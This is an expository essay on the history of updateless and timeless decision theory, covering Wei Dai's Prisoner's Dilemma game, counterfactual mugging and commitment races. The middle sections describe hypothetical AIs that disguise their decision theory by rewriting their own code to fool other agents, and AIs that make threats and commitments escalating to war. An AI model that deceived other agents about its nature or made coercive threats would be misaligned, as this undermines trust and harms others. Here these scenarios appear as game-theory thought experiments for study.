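Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and your AI gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit an AI that follows TDT, all three cooperate and yours gets 5.

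You do better by submitting the CDT player, whichever decision theory you follow. The other players read the code, so your submission affects them causally, and CDT and TDT therefore agree about its consequences. Nobody else is submitting anything, so Yudkowsky's argument from the dispute about hidden code, that designers' choices are correlated, doesn't apply here.

### Whether TDT fails by its own standard

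A designer who follows TDT makes the right submission, so this version does not show that TDT gives bad advice. Dai's charge of inconsistency rests on a second version, in which you play the game yourself and can rewrite your own code beforehand. He argued that if enough is at stake, you would replace TDT with some theory that defects. Omega's AIs cannot rewrite themselves, so they would not switch along with you.

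Yudkowsky had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which an agent's payoff depends on the decisions it makes and not on the algorithm that produces them. He answered that Dai's game falls outside this class. Listing what your AI gets for each move, depending on the program that makes it, shows why:

| Program you submit | Payoff if it cooperates | Payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|
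| A separate program, such as a CDT player | 5 | 6 |
| The same computation as Omega's AIs | 5 | 1 |

A program that shares its computation with Omega's AIs gets 1 by defecting, because they defect too, while the other program gets 6. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds as he worded it. But he had also criticized philosophers for not first looking at "which agents walk away with huge heaps of money", and in Dai's game that agent is the CDT player. Defenders of CDT have long made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, saying that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, so anyone who rejects their complaint needs a reason to accept Yudkowsky's.

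He tried to give one years later. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) considered a tournament between one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that includes TDT and UDT. With the standard payoffs, and every pair playing once, each LDT agent gets 490 and the CDT agent gets 594. A reader, Jaime Sevilla Molina, objected that the LDT agents aren't losing, because they would get far less if they defected (99 each with these payoffs). That objection doesn't address Dai's question, which was which kind of agent one would rather be.

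Yudkowsky imagined replacing the CDT agent with "LDT-Prime", which runs a slightly different algorithm from the other players and so does not see its choice as correlated with theirs. It would defect and also get 594, and it would still do well in Newcomb's problem. So the CDT agent's advantage comes from being different from the other players, not from using CDT.

His second argument concerned fairness. An LDT agent and a CDT agent each come across a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the money, while the CDT agent takes it, pointing out that Omega has already gone. The CDT agent considers the test fair because everyone is offered the same $20. The LDT agent thinks they face different consequences for the same act, as they do in the tournament, where 98 opponents mirror the LDT agent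 and none mirror the CDT agent.

The comparison makes the complaint about fairness easier to accept, but the street case is more contrived because Omega has to single out one algorithm for punishment. A crowd of similar agents with one odd member could easily arise without Omega, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the tournament seems natural or realistic in some sense. He also conceded that the orphanage example, taken at face value, technically refutes the general claim that LDT does well on every problem CDT regards as fair and on others too.

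### Small groups that defect together

LDT-Prime defects alone, but a small group of agents that mirror one another could do the same. Yudkowsky had already described such a group in 2009. Its members choose alike, outsiders cannot recognize them, and their choice has no logical connection with anyone else's. If everyone else cooperates regardless, the group does better by defecting when it makes up less than the usual threshold of a fifth of all players. In a group of 5 percent, each member expects 5.75 from defecting instead of 5, because she rarely meets another member. In a group of half the population, she would expect only 3.5. The CDT player in Omega's game is the limiting case, a group so small that its members never play each other.

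Yudkowsky thought the conditions for such a group were much harder to meet than Dai's examples suggested. If a population is divided into ten equal groups and each regards itself as independent of the others, each will expect 5.5 from defecting and 5 from cooperating. They all defect and get 1. "We can't all act on unusual reasons and end up doing the same thing," Yudkowsky wrote. The groups were wrong to treat their choices as independent, because they all reached them by the same argument, which connects them into one group that includes everybody.

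For the same reason, a player can't leave a large group by deliberately basing her move on random noise, just as no designer could gain by giving herself a brain lesion. Yudkowsky inferred that a lack of correlation might be a resource that agents can use up but not renew, and that AI designers should avoid destroying whatever they have. He stressed that his understanding was shaky and that he would not try to exploit any of this in real life.

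His argument doesn't apply to accidental differences, such as the original designer's lesion. One participant imagined Bob, who is born among TDT agents with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT. In blind Prisoner's Dilemmas, Bob gets 6 from each neighbour, where a TDT agent would get 5. The participant asked what would stop evolution from producing more Bobs. With the standard payoffs, TDT agents stop cooperating only when fewer than a fifth of their opponents mirror them, so people like Bob could grow to almost four fifths of the population before that happened.

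### Answering the submission with defection

The calculation that gives Omega's AIs 2.5 for cooperating assumes your submission is fixed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they defected whenever you submitted a CDT player, to give you a reason to submit a TDT player. Your CDT player would then get 1, so you would do better to submit a TDT player and get 5. Carrying out this threat would reduce the expected payoff of each of Omega's AIs from 2.5 to 1, but they wouldn't have to carry it out if you foresaw it and submitted a TDT player.

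Dai replied that the game now had at least two equilibria and asked how to choose between them. In one, you submit CDT and the others tolerate it. In the other, they would punish you for submitting CDT, so you submit TDT. He then changed the rules to remove the threat of punishment. Omega would build its AIs after you had finished yours and give them your AI's code as a fixed fact about the world. They would not know that you existed, so they would have no one to deter from submitting CDT.

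Yudkowsky thought the TDT players might infer that someone had written the CDT player's code. He argued that the CDT player was irrelevant, because you had decided to defect when you submitted it. You might as well have handed Omega a piece of cardboard marked "D". If TDT players are unlikely enough to meet the cardboard, they may go on cooperating. The cardboard will then score 6 against them, but this does not make it more rational than they are.

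He was careful with this argument, because a piece of cardboard marked "take one box" does better in Newcomb's problem than a CDT agent. He asked who wrote on the cardboard. If nobody did, the mark doesn't depend on a prediction of how others will respond, and nobody can influence it. But you wrote "D" because you expected TDT players to cooperate anyway. Your choice depends on your prediction of theirs, so he said you were begging the question by assuming that they must treat your choice as fixed.

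Dai admitted that his fix was unconvincing and offered another version without the separate designer. In this version, Omega's AIs read your source code and move first. You then learn what they did and make your own move. If you follow CDT, you defect, because nothing you do can affect a move they have already made. They foresee this and cooperate for the same reason as before. Dai argued that a TDT agent who knew this game was coming would first turn itself into a CDT agent.

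Yudkowsky replied that this should never happen, because anything that gave a TDT agent a reason to become a CDT agent would equally give it a reason just to defect. The table shows that the two choices have different payoffs. If a TDT agent defects without rewriting itself, Omega's AIs defect too and it gets 1. If it rewrites itself so that they can't distinguish it from an agent that followed CDT from the start, and they don't punish such agents, it gets 6. Dai's reason for rewriting was that the AIs would be unable to tell the difference.

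The disguise works only if Omega's AIs do not suspect it. One participant pointed out that posing as a lifelong follower of CDT becomes less convincing as more agents do it, so the agents who want to pose must agree on which of them may. According to Dai, the disguise would be convincing if everyone knew that Omega mostly picks players who have always followed CDT. If the AIs then punished every CDT player, they would mostly be punishing players who had never considered doing anything else. They would lose 1.5 each time and seldom deter anyone, so their threat to punish is not very credible.

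So whether a TDT agent would rewrite itself depends on whether Omega's AIs would punish it for doing so, and they have to decide whether it would go ahead anyway. TDT did not determine which side should give way. The game therefore shows more clearly that TDT is incomplete than that it is contradictory. Yudkowsky similarly named the theory's incompleteness about logical ordering as the key issue. Dai agreed that this was a big part of the problem, but doubted that solving it would be enough.

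### Which decision comes first

In Dai's last version, Omega's AIs move before you do, yet your disposition to defect determines what they do. Dai concluded that reasoning about such agents requires a logical order of decisions rather than the order of their moves in time. He suggested basing this order on which agent can simulate the other. Suppose A has reliable information about B's source code and enough computing power to work out what B will do, but B cannot do the same to A. B's decision then comes first in the logical order. B can choose knowing that A will respond to its choice, and A has to take that choice as given.

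In the game of Chicken, being able to predict the other driver can be a disadvantage. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 3 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Suppose driver B throws the steering wheel out of the window. Driver A foresees this and swerves, because 1 is better than 0. If A could not foresee or observe what B did, B would gain nothing by giving up the wheel.

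In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who can predict her opponent wins every round. Participants also mentioned warfare, where it helps to know the enemy's plans, and haggling, where a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name one first. Being predictable doesn't help the predicted player in these cases as it does in Chicken, where B wants A to know about the missing steering wheel.

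Computing power decides the order in some of these games. A player of rock-paper-scissors could adopt the rule "play whatever beats my opponent's move" and then simulate the opponent. A participant replied that she could not simulate an opponent who derives his move from a googolplex of digits of pi, which only he can compute. If both had the same limited running time, each could start from a random number, scramble it repeatedly with a cryptographic function until time had almost run out, and use the result to pick a move. Neither could then work out the other's move in time.

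The Prisoner's Dilemma resembles Chicken in this respect. Dai considered two similar but not identical agents, the second of which has enough computing power to work out the first one's move exactly. Once it knows that move, the correlation is gone, and it defects. The first agent expects this and also defects, so both get 1, although they might have cooperated if the second had been less powerful. Another participant asked why the second agent would work out the first one's move if doing so led to this result. Dai replied that in his new theory the agent had no choice, because the part of the program that does the mathematics determines how thoroughly to investigate.

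Yudkowsky considered results like this a sign that something was wrong. He argued that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, because it can always act as it would have acted with less. Both players in Chicken want to go first, so he expected that neither would, and that no fixed order would be the answer. Dai objected that a TDT agent can't simply decide to think less, because its opponents might do the same or might not believe that it had. An agent that everyone knows is too weak to predict others doesn't have these difficulties. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners" and said he would feel better about TDT if someone could explain why such agents should win.

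Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an agent who predicts what someone will do must give in to it. If a blackmailer threatens to destroy the universe, himself included, unless you pay a ransom, you can resolve in advance never to pay, even if he has resolved to ignore your resolution. If someone offers to trade silver for gold on terms that benefit you both, you can resolve to accept. An agent that responds to offers and ignores threats gives others a reason to make offers. But to follow this policy, an agent has to know which demands count as threats, and two agents may disagree about that.

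### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described how badly such a disagreement could end. He considered agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He called them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. This order, like Dai's logical order, is not the order in clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the others while making its own choices, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far.

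Agents risk committing themselves before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Both are respectable standards of fairness, but they sometimes divide the gains differently. When the AIs meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. Both would have gained if both had learned more before committing, but each had reason to fear that waiting would let the other exploit it.

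Updateless decision theory, which evaluates choices from the agent's prior, makes the race more pressing. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a UDT agent in effect decides before agents that update on what they observe, so it can bully them in games like Chicken or refuse to let them bully it. Two UDT agents decide at the same time, so neither has this advantage over the other. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

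Some proposals try to slow the race. In one, commitments bind only after a waiting period, at the end of which each agent confirms or withdraws its own in light of the others' decisions. The delay would lead to new races, which the proposal also has to handle. Another idea is for Alice to choose a decision theory that rewards Bob for doing his part in an outcome she considers good for them both. If she always swerves for a Bob who never does, his best policy is never to swerve, so she gives him his highest payoff only when he visibly does his part, which makes doing it his best policy. But this requires Alice to study Bob closely, and a player in a commitment race may be afraid to learn too much about her opponent.

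Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was serious, and people still disagree about whether it is. According to the title of an April 2025 post, commitment races are a technical problem that a superintelligent AI could easily solve. A year later the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off. The agenda cites Kokotajlo's essay.

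### Dai's list of open problems

Dai returned to his counterexample in September 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had presented FDT as a clear advance in decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023), he suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this line of thought as a source of new puzzles. He listed seven:

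1. People seem to have values that refer to themselves, such as wanting to survive. An agent with such values has reason to change them, and UDT avoids the difficulty only by assuming that the agent has none.
2. Commitment races extend into logical time, and it is unclear how an agent could be updateless about mathematical facts as well as observations.
3. UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's place among possible observers as different preferences. Dai asked whether this is right and where such preferences come from.
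4. If a population consists mostly of TDT or UDT agents, and nobody can identify the few CDT agents, the CDT agents do better in random one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Humans do not, so how should they reason about logical correlation?
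7. It is unclear how to define claims about what would follow if a computation had a certain output, and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

The fourth of the seven problems is the submission game without Omega or a designer. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them, and he was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track.

In 2026, seventeen years after Dai posted the game, a participant returned to the thread with a partial explanation. The formal versions of UDT that people had developed since then were meant to solve games in which every player wants the same outcome, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* shows that when all players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives them the highest expected utility they can get. A player can then adopt UDT without worrying that someone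 else will profit by deviating.

Dai ruled out a common goal by making one AI want paperclips and the other staples. If all three players wanted only the highest total payoff, even a CDT player would cooperate, because the total is 10 when both cooperate, 6 when one does and 2 when neither does. But his CDT player wants the 6 for itself, so the guarantee for players with a common goal does not apply.

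## From choosing for one's copies to ignoring what one has observed

Dai and Yudkowsky had most of their dispute about hidden code in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that sets out the first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT1. Like TDT, UDT1 tells an agent to choose the output of the computation it carries out, but it doesn't have the agent begin by discarding the worlds that its observations rule out. Copies that receive the same input can cooperate even if they discard those worlds, so the reasons for keeping them have to come from other problems.

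### A world that calls the agent as a subroutine

Dai treats the universe as a program that calls the agent's algorithm, S, as a subroutine, much as a payroll program might call a routine that calculates tax. The agent can't change the program's text, but what happens when the program runs depends on what S returns.

To set up UDT1, a designer gives S a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function that ranks the different ways they might run. S then handles an input X as follows:

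1. It takes one possible output, Y, and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It estimates how the world programs would then run. It usually can't work this out exactly, so a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities to the possible runs.
3. It averages the utilities of those runs, using these probabilities.
4. It does the same for every other possible output, and returns the one with the highest average.

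If E1 stands for a possible run of P1, E2 for a possible run of P2 and so on, S looks for the Y that maximizes

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

where P_Y is the mathematical intuition's probability on the supposition that S returns Y. In the simplest case, the value of a run of one program doesn't depend on how the others run. The agent's preferences then reduce to a fixed weight for each program and a utility for each of its runs. The weights have the role of prior probabilities. X determines which of its outputs S is choosing, but it never changes the weights, and this is what makes the theory updateless.

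Dai left two large gaps. Nobody had a good general method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, so his theory treats the mathematical intuition as a black box. There was also no known way to translate a person's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs.

### The copies' game as a world program

The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs takes only a few lines:

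```
def game():
    row = S(X)
    column = S(X)
    return payoffs(row, column)
```

Suppose S maximizes Row's payoff. Row and Column both play whatever S returns on X, so S compares 5 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and returns "cooperate". It would return the same if it maximized Column's payoff or the total, which is 10 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection.

The utility function has to name a particular player because it ranks runs of programs and has no term for "me". The same S runs in both rooms, so if its goal is to maximize Row's payoff, it has that goal in Column's room too. This makes no difference as long as the copies always make the same move and the payoffs are symmetric, but it matters once the copies have different roles.

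Now suppose that another team has written Column's program, S2, in a different language, and that it always returns the same output as S. The third line of the world program becomes `column = S2(X)`, so the world program calls S only once. Dai distinguishes between the computational consequences of an output, which arise in programs that call S, and its logical consequences, which also include effects on programs mathematically related to S. If the mathematical intuition detects that S2 is equivalent to S, the comparison is still 5 against 1. Dai also mentions looser relationships, such as a program that agrees with S on only some inputs, or one that returns just the first bit of S's output.

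If Column runs an unrelated program, T, its move doesn't depend on S's output, so S defects, as a CDT agent would. In intermediate cases, the usual threshold of 20 percentage points applies. UDT1 therefore needs no special rule for copies, but it relies heavily on the mathematical intuition to identify how programs are related.

One commenter suggested making this easier by having the world program call an "oracle" that returns the agent's future output. The agent would substitute each possible choice for the oracle's answer, simulate the world and pick the choice with the best result. It would then one-box in Newcomb's problem, and would avoid an infinite regress because it never simulates the oracle. The reply was that an AI that met Omega in real life would have to find the oracle calls for itself, and that anyone who marked them in advance might already have solved most of the problem.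 Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave alike. An AI would have to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers, and allow for that uncertainty when it chooses.

### A call in a world that did not happen

Both rooms exist in the copies' game, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the second "room" is in a world that never came about. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You know that Omega is honest and predicts well. You will never meet it again, and you first heard of the game after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

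Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), but after the coin lands tails, paying loses you $100.

Dai turned the problem into a world program. He swapped the sides of the coin, so that heads is the losing side, and gave the agent $100 to start with. A slightly simplified version looks like this:

```
def mugging(coin):
    balance = 100
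    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

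UDT1 pays. The call to `predict` has the same role as the second call to S in the copies' game. Just as the output of S on X determined the move of a machine in another room, the output of S on "heads" determines what a predictor concludes in the tails world, whether the predictor runs S or reasons about it in some other way. UDT1 requires only that the way a world program runs depends on what S returns, which is true in both cases.

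Paying can be better even if the prediction is imperfect. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing 100 + 5,000b, so paying is better if a − b exceeds 1/100. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is the amount given up on one side, $100, divided by the amount gained on the other, $10,000.

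An agent that updates on seeing heads removes the tails world, including the predictor, from its calculation. It then compares ending up with $0 if it pays with ending up with $100 if it refuses, so it refuses. Understanding logical correlation doesn't help, because the agent has already dropped the only world in which the correlation would bring it any money. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments on Dai's post that he didn't know how to handle the problem, and that it lay outside the class of problems he had designed TDT for.

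Copies with identical inputs do not have this difficulty. Both receive X in the same world, so learning X rules out neither of them, and an agent that updates on X still compares 5 with 1. Such copies can therefore cooperate without being updateless, so their cooperation is no reason to prefer UDT to TDT.

### How an agent that never updates can learn

Dai used an urn example to argue that an agent can learn without changing its prior. The urn contains five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without replacing them. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and it wants the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

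Suppose the first ball is red. In the orders that begin with white, S is never called on the history "red", so its output for that history cannot affect the score, and S can leave those orders out of the comparison. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is also red in four cases out of nine. The best output is therefore 4/9, which is also what a Bayesian gets by updating. S has used the first draw to improve its prediction without setting the probability of any order to zero.

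UDT1 gives the same answers as Bayesian updating unless a world that the observation rules out depends on what S returns for that observation. Most everyday decisions don't involve this dependence. In counterfactual mugging, Omega creates it by predicting, in the tails world, what S would return after observing heads.

The two approaches also give different answers when the number of copies depends on the coin. Yudkowsky gave an example in which you wake up in a red room if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, a googolplex of copies of you wake up in green rooms and one wakes up in a red room. You wake up and see red. Someone who thought she was equally likely to be any of the copies would be practically certain of tails, because after heads she would almost certainly have seen green. But each world program calls S on the input "red" exactly once, so a bet on that input counts equally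 in both, and S bets as if the chance of tails were 50 percent.

Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite". He still thought he might have to accept Dai's theory, because an agent that expected to face counterfactual muggings would want to behave as the theory recommends, and he knew of no simpler algorithm that behaved that way.

### A copy that sees the other's move

The Prisoner's Dilemma can produce the same conflict as counterfactual mugging if the copies move in turn. Suppose two machines both run S and play for the standard payoffs, and a fair coin decides which moves first. The first machine learns only that it is moving first, and the second learns what the first did.

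| First move | Response | First mover gets | Second mover gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both machines always cooperate, each gets 5 whether it moves first or second. If they cooperate when they move first but defect when they see cooperation, each gets 6 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 3.

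If a selfish machine moves second and updates on having seen the other cooperate, it takes the coin toss and the first move as fixed. It can then get 5 by cooperating or 6 by defecting, so it defects. As with Dai's agent that could work out its opponent's move, the correlation disappears once the machine knows the other's move. If the first machine foresees this, it will defect too, and both will get 1.

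UDT1 counts both results of the coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, this machine would have moved first and its copy would have run S on the same input, "the other cooperated". If S returns "defect" on that input, the machine gets 1 more when it moves second and 5 less when it moves first. S cooperates because cooperating averages 5 and defecting averages 3.

This argument depends on the fair coin. Suppose one machine always moved second and its designer cared only about its payoff. Even before the game began, a designer who took the first machine's cooperation as given would compare 6 for defecting with 5 for cooperating. The only reason left to cooperate would be that the first machine might predict the response and defect if it expected defection. With the coin, S should cooperate even if the first move is certain to be "cooperate", because each machine could have been in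 either position.

Because neither machine's input identifies which machine it is, S gives the same answer whether its utility function refers to the first machine built or the second. If the input did include a label, UDT1 could no longer represent two selfish copies, because a utility function that referred only to machine A's payoff would lead machine B to sacrifice its own payoff for A's. Dai later included this difficulty with self-referring values among his open problems.

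In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a machine that updates could still cooperate if it cared enough about its copy's payoff. In counterfactual mugging, concern for others gives an updating agent no reason to pay, because only the agent itself could have benefited, in a world that did not come about. That makes counterfactual mugging a better test of updatelessness than any version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

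### Whether to pay Omega

Nesov pointed out that anyone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that made refusing more expensive than paying. One commenter on his post argued for paying even without a contract, by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. In that case, Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but its simulation showed that you would have refused to pay $100. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Both situations are equally likely before the toss, so you should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when Omega asks.

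The last step is open to dispute. Someone who refuses to pay can agree that it is good to be disposed to pay, and that it would have been good to sign the contract. She can still point out that she has no contract, and that paying Omega after losing the toss would only leave her $100 poorer. In the copies' game, by contrast, a copy that cooperates ends up with 5 instead of 1.

In a symmetrical version of the problem, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it fallen the other way. A person who pays in both cases always gains $9,900, while a person who refuses in both gets nothing. This resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma between the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails. But an agent that updates can also do well here if it treats paying after heads as evidence that it would have paid after tails. This version therefore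 supports taking correlation into account but barely changes the case for updatelessness.

Another commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Under UDT1, the worlds that contain No-mega keep their prior weight even after you have met Omega, because No-mega's gift depends on what S returns on meeting Omega. Suppose the world contains No-mega with probability r and otherwise contains Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − r) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000r, so S should pay only if r is below about 33 percent.

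One reader had objected that an agent should use its current probabilities, but after doing a similar calculation accepted that the answer depends on the prior. The same reader then complained that the usual explanations of why UDT pays are incomplete. Defenders of paying can answer that a being who rewards people for paying Omega is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. This is plausible for invented beings about whom nobody has any evidence. But in such cases an updateless agent still depends on a prior that no observation can correct, which is a serious weakness of the theory.

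Some participants also proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have explained how to build a safe superintelligent AI if the coin had landed differently, and now asks you to murder fifteen people. One participant accepted the deal. Another replied that anyone who seems to receive such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. This is a good reason not to act on UDT in practice, but the offer is real by assumption, so the reply does not settle whether UDT is right about this case.

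### Dai's route through anthropic reasoning

Dai began thinking about choosing for all his copies long before he considered counterfactual mugging. In January 1998, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he announced a mailing list called everything-list, where participants discussed the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. If they do, there are many copies of each person, and it is unclear how someone should reason about which copy she is. Anthropic reasoning addresses this by treating a person as one member of a reference class of observers, but people disagree about who belongs in the class.

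Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, proposed a way to avoid the problem. He imagined a non-conscious oracle that answers questions to achieve some goal, such as social welfare. To choose an answer, it finds every instance of itself, in all possible worlds, that is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would follow if all these instances gave it, and then it gives the answer with the best consequences. Conscious beings could do the same. Someone offered a bet on a coin toss knows that indistinguishable instances of herself exist in worlds where it landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails. She can compare the consequences of all of them accepting the bet with those of all of them refusing it, without needing the probability that the coin landed heads.

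Jacques Mallah objected that she would still need to know how much weight to give the heads worlds and the tails worlds, and that this weight functions as a probability. Dai answered that anthropic reasoning can't be separated from decision theory, because beliefs that don't affect actions could be anything. Mallah had a point about the weights, which reappear in UDT1, but as part of the agent's preferences.

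The oracle's rule is very close to UDT1. It makes a single choice for all instances and counts the consequences in every world. But the bettor in Dai's example has not seen the coin, so the example doesn't show a conflict between updating and not updating.

In *decision theory papers*, posted in April 2002, Dai (2002) asked who else on the list was interested in decision theory for the hypothesis that all universes exist. He recommended a paper by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. UDT1's mathematical intuition is meant for such agents.

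Two months later, Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, argued against reasoning as though one were a random sample from all observers. He described four copies of a person, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The A copies see the millionth binary digit of pi, and the B copies see the opposite digit. None of them knows the digit of pi or which copy it is, and each has to guess the digit of pi. In one version, a correct guess by A2 wins the original person a stereo, and a correct guess by any other copy wins that person a television, which is worth more.

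If all four guess the digit they see, the A copies are right and the original gets a television and a stereo. If all four guess the opposite digit, the B copies are right and the original gets two televisions. A copy that thinks of itself as a random one of the four will guess the opposite digit, because that gives it a one-in-two chance of a television instead of a one-in-four chance of a television and a one-in-four chance of a stereo. But a person might well prefer one of each to two televisions. Dai's solution was to consider himself to be all four copies "simultaneously" and choose the guess that led to the better pair of prizes.

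Hal Finney, another member of the list, doubted that this could apply to the first version, in which the prizes were pleasant experiences for the copies themselves. He thought the values of experiences in completely independent copies should add up. On 27 June, Dai withdrew his claim that the self-sampling assumption was incorrect and said he thought he had only been using it wrongly.

He also did not keep to the rule of choosing for all copies at once. The *Timeline* dates his framework for multiverse decision theory to 11 August 2002. In it, a strategy passes if no observer could do better by switching while all the other observers they might be keep to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, this test would favour mutual defection over cooperation, since a copy that switched alone from cooperating to defecting would get 6 instead of 5.

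In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote that the 2001 post already contained the essential idea, which he had considered "a really alien way of reasoning and making decisions". He hadn't taken it much further because he was less interested in AI at the time and believed an AI should be able to come up with such ideas by itself.

Dai wrote that he reached the 2009 version by thinking about the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent there cannot add anything to what exists or remove anything from it, so Dai asked what the consequences of a choice could be, if not logical ones.

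He had spent days polishing the post because he expected to have to defend it against Yudkowsky's still unpublished theory. Instead, Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding what he regarded as the key insight behind TDT. Yudkowsky had been saving the insight for a PhD thesis or another publication, and was also using the problem to test people who wanted to work on AI.

### Who first proposed not updating

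Dai credited Nesov with both counterfactual mugging and its no-update solution. He said he had only understood Nesov's idea and restated it in a way that was easier to follow. Nesov had been advocating the approach for months and had designed counterfactual mugging to show where it applied. He didn't think the idea was very new, because he saw it as ordinary expected utility maximization applied to an agent's whole strategy rather than to each decision separately. Dai told him that his ideas were very good but were scattered across comments that were hard to understand for anyone who hadn't already had the same thought.

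Yudkowsky at first tentatively attributed the mugging problem to Gary Drescher. Drescher then joined the discussion and explained that his book *Good and Real* contains a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations. He argues there that a player should give up the $1,000 even when the large box is empty, for the sake of the million that would have been in it if a random event had turned out differently. Like Nesov, he uses the original probabilities of the random event. He thought Nesov's problem was an improvement because it needs only one simulation and because Omega tells the player how the coin landed, whereas the player in Drescher's version has to work out the result.

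Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon had also found a rule of this kind, about four months before Nesov posted his. They never wrote it up properly, partly because they did not think it central enough. The rule did not explain how to reason about algorithms that refer to each other's output, and it assumed an agent that already knew every mathematical fact. Rayhawk later wondered whether they had underestimated it. The problem had an earlier version too. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran of a very similar problem devised by someone called Korff.

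The word "updateless" appears in Yudkowsky's comments on Dai's post and soon became the usual name. "Nesov-Dai decision theory" was an alternative for a while. That name would have been fair, since Nesov contributed the refusal to update and the problem that motivates it, and Dai contributed the world programs, which allow a single calculation to include both a copy in another room and a predictor in another world.

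### How much UDT owes to the Prisoner's Dilemma

*List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) includes the Prisoner's Dilemma as only one of many problems, alongside Newcomb's problem, the nature of decisions, how to choose if all possible worlds exist, and how to reason about unproved mathematics. It also includes Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking. In the comments, Dai traced his interest in such problems to a 1997 post about how people would deal with probabilities once it became possible to copy minds. He said he had no interest in AI at that time.

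He was more explicit in a 2023 comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where he described anthropic reasoning as "my original reason to start thinking in the 'updateless' direction". He listed cooperation with a psychological twin among several problems that UDT had seemed to solve at once.

His earlier writing fits this account. The 2001 post doesn't mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, although two copies following its rule would have cooperated. In April 2009, four months before he published UDT1, Dai still wasn't convinced that players should cooperate in the one-shot game, and he spent the following week arguing that Alice should design a defector. He probably wouldn't have done so if he had built a decision theory to justify cooperation.

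The game had more influence on Yudkowsky, whose Golden Law came out of an exchange with Dai about superrationality. It may have influenced UDT indirectly through him, over years of discussion in which both took part, but nothing Dai wrote about the origins of his theory gives it a larger role.

The Prisoner's Dilemma was an important test of UDT1 from the day Dai posted it. Exact copies were easy to handle, but opponents that only partly resemble the agent are harder, because Dai had left estimating how much their moves depend on S's output to a mathematical intuition that nobody knew how to build.

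## Copies with different inputs and the choice of a whole policy

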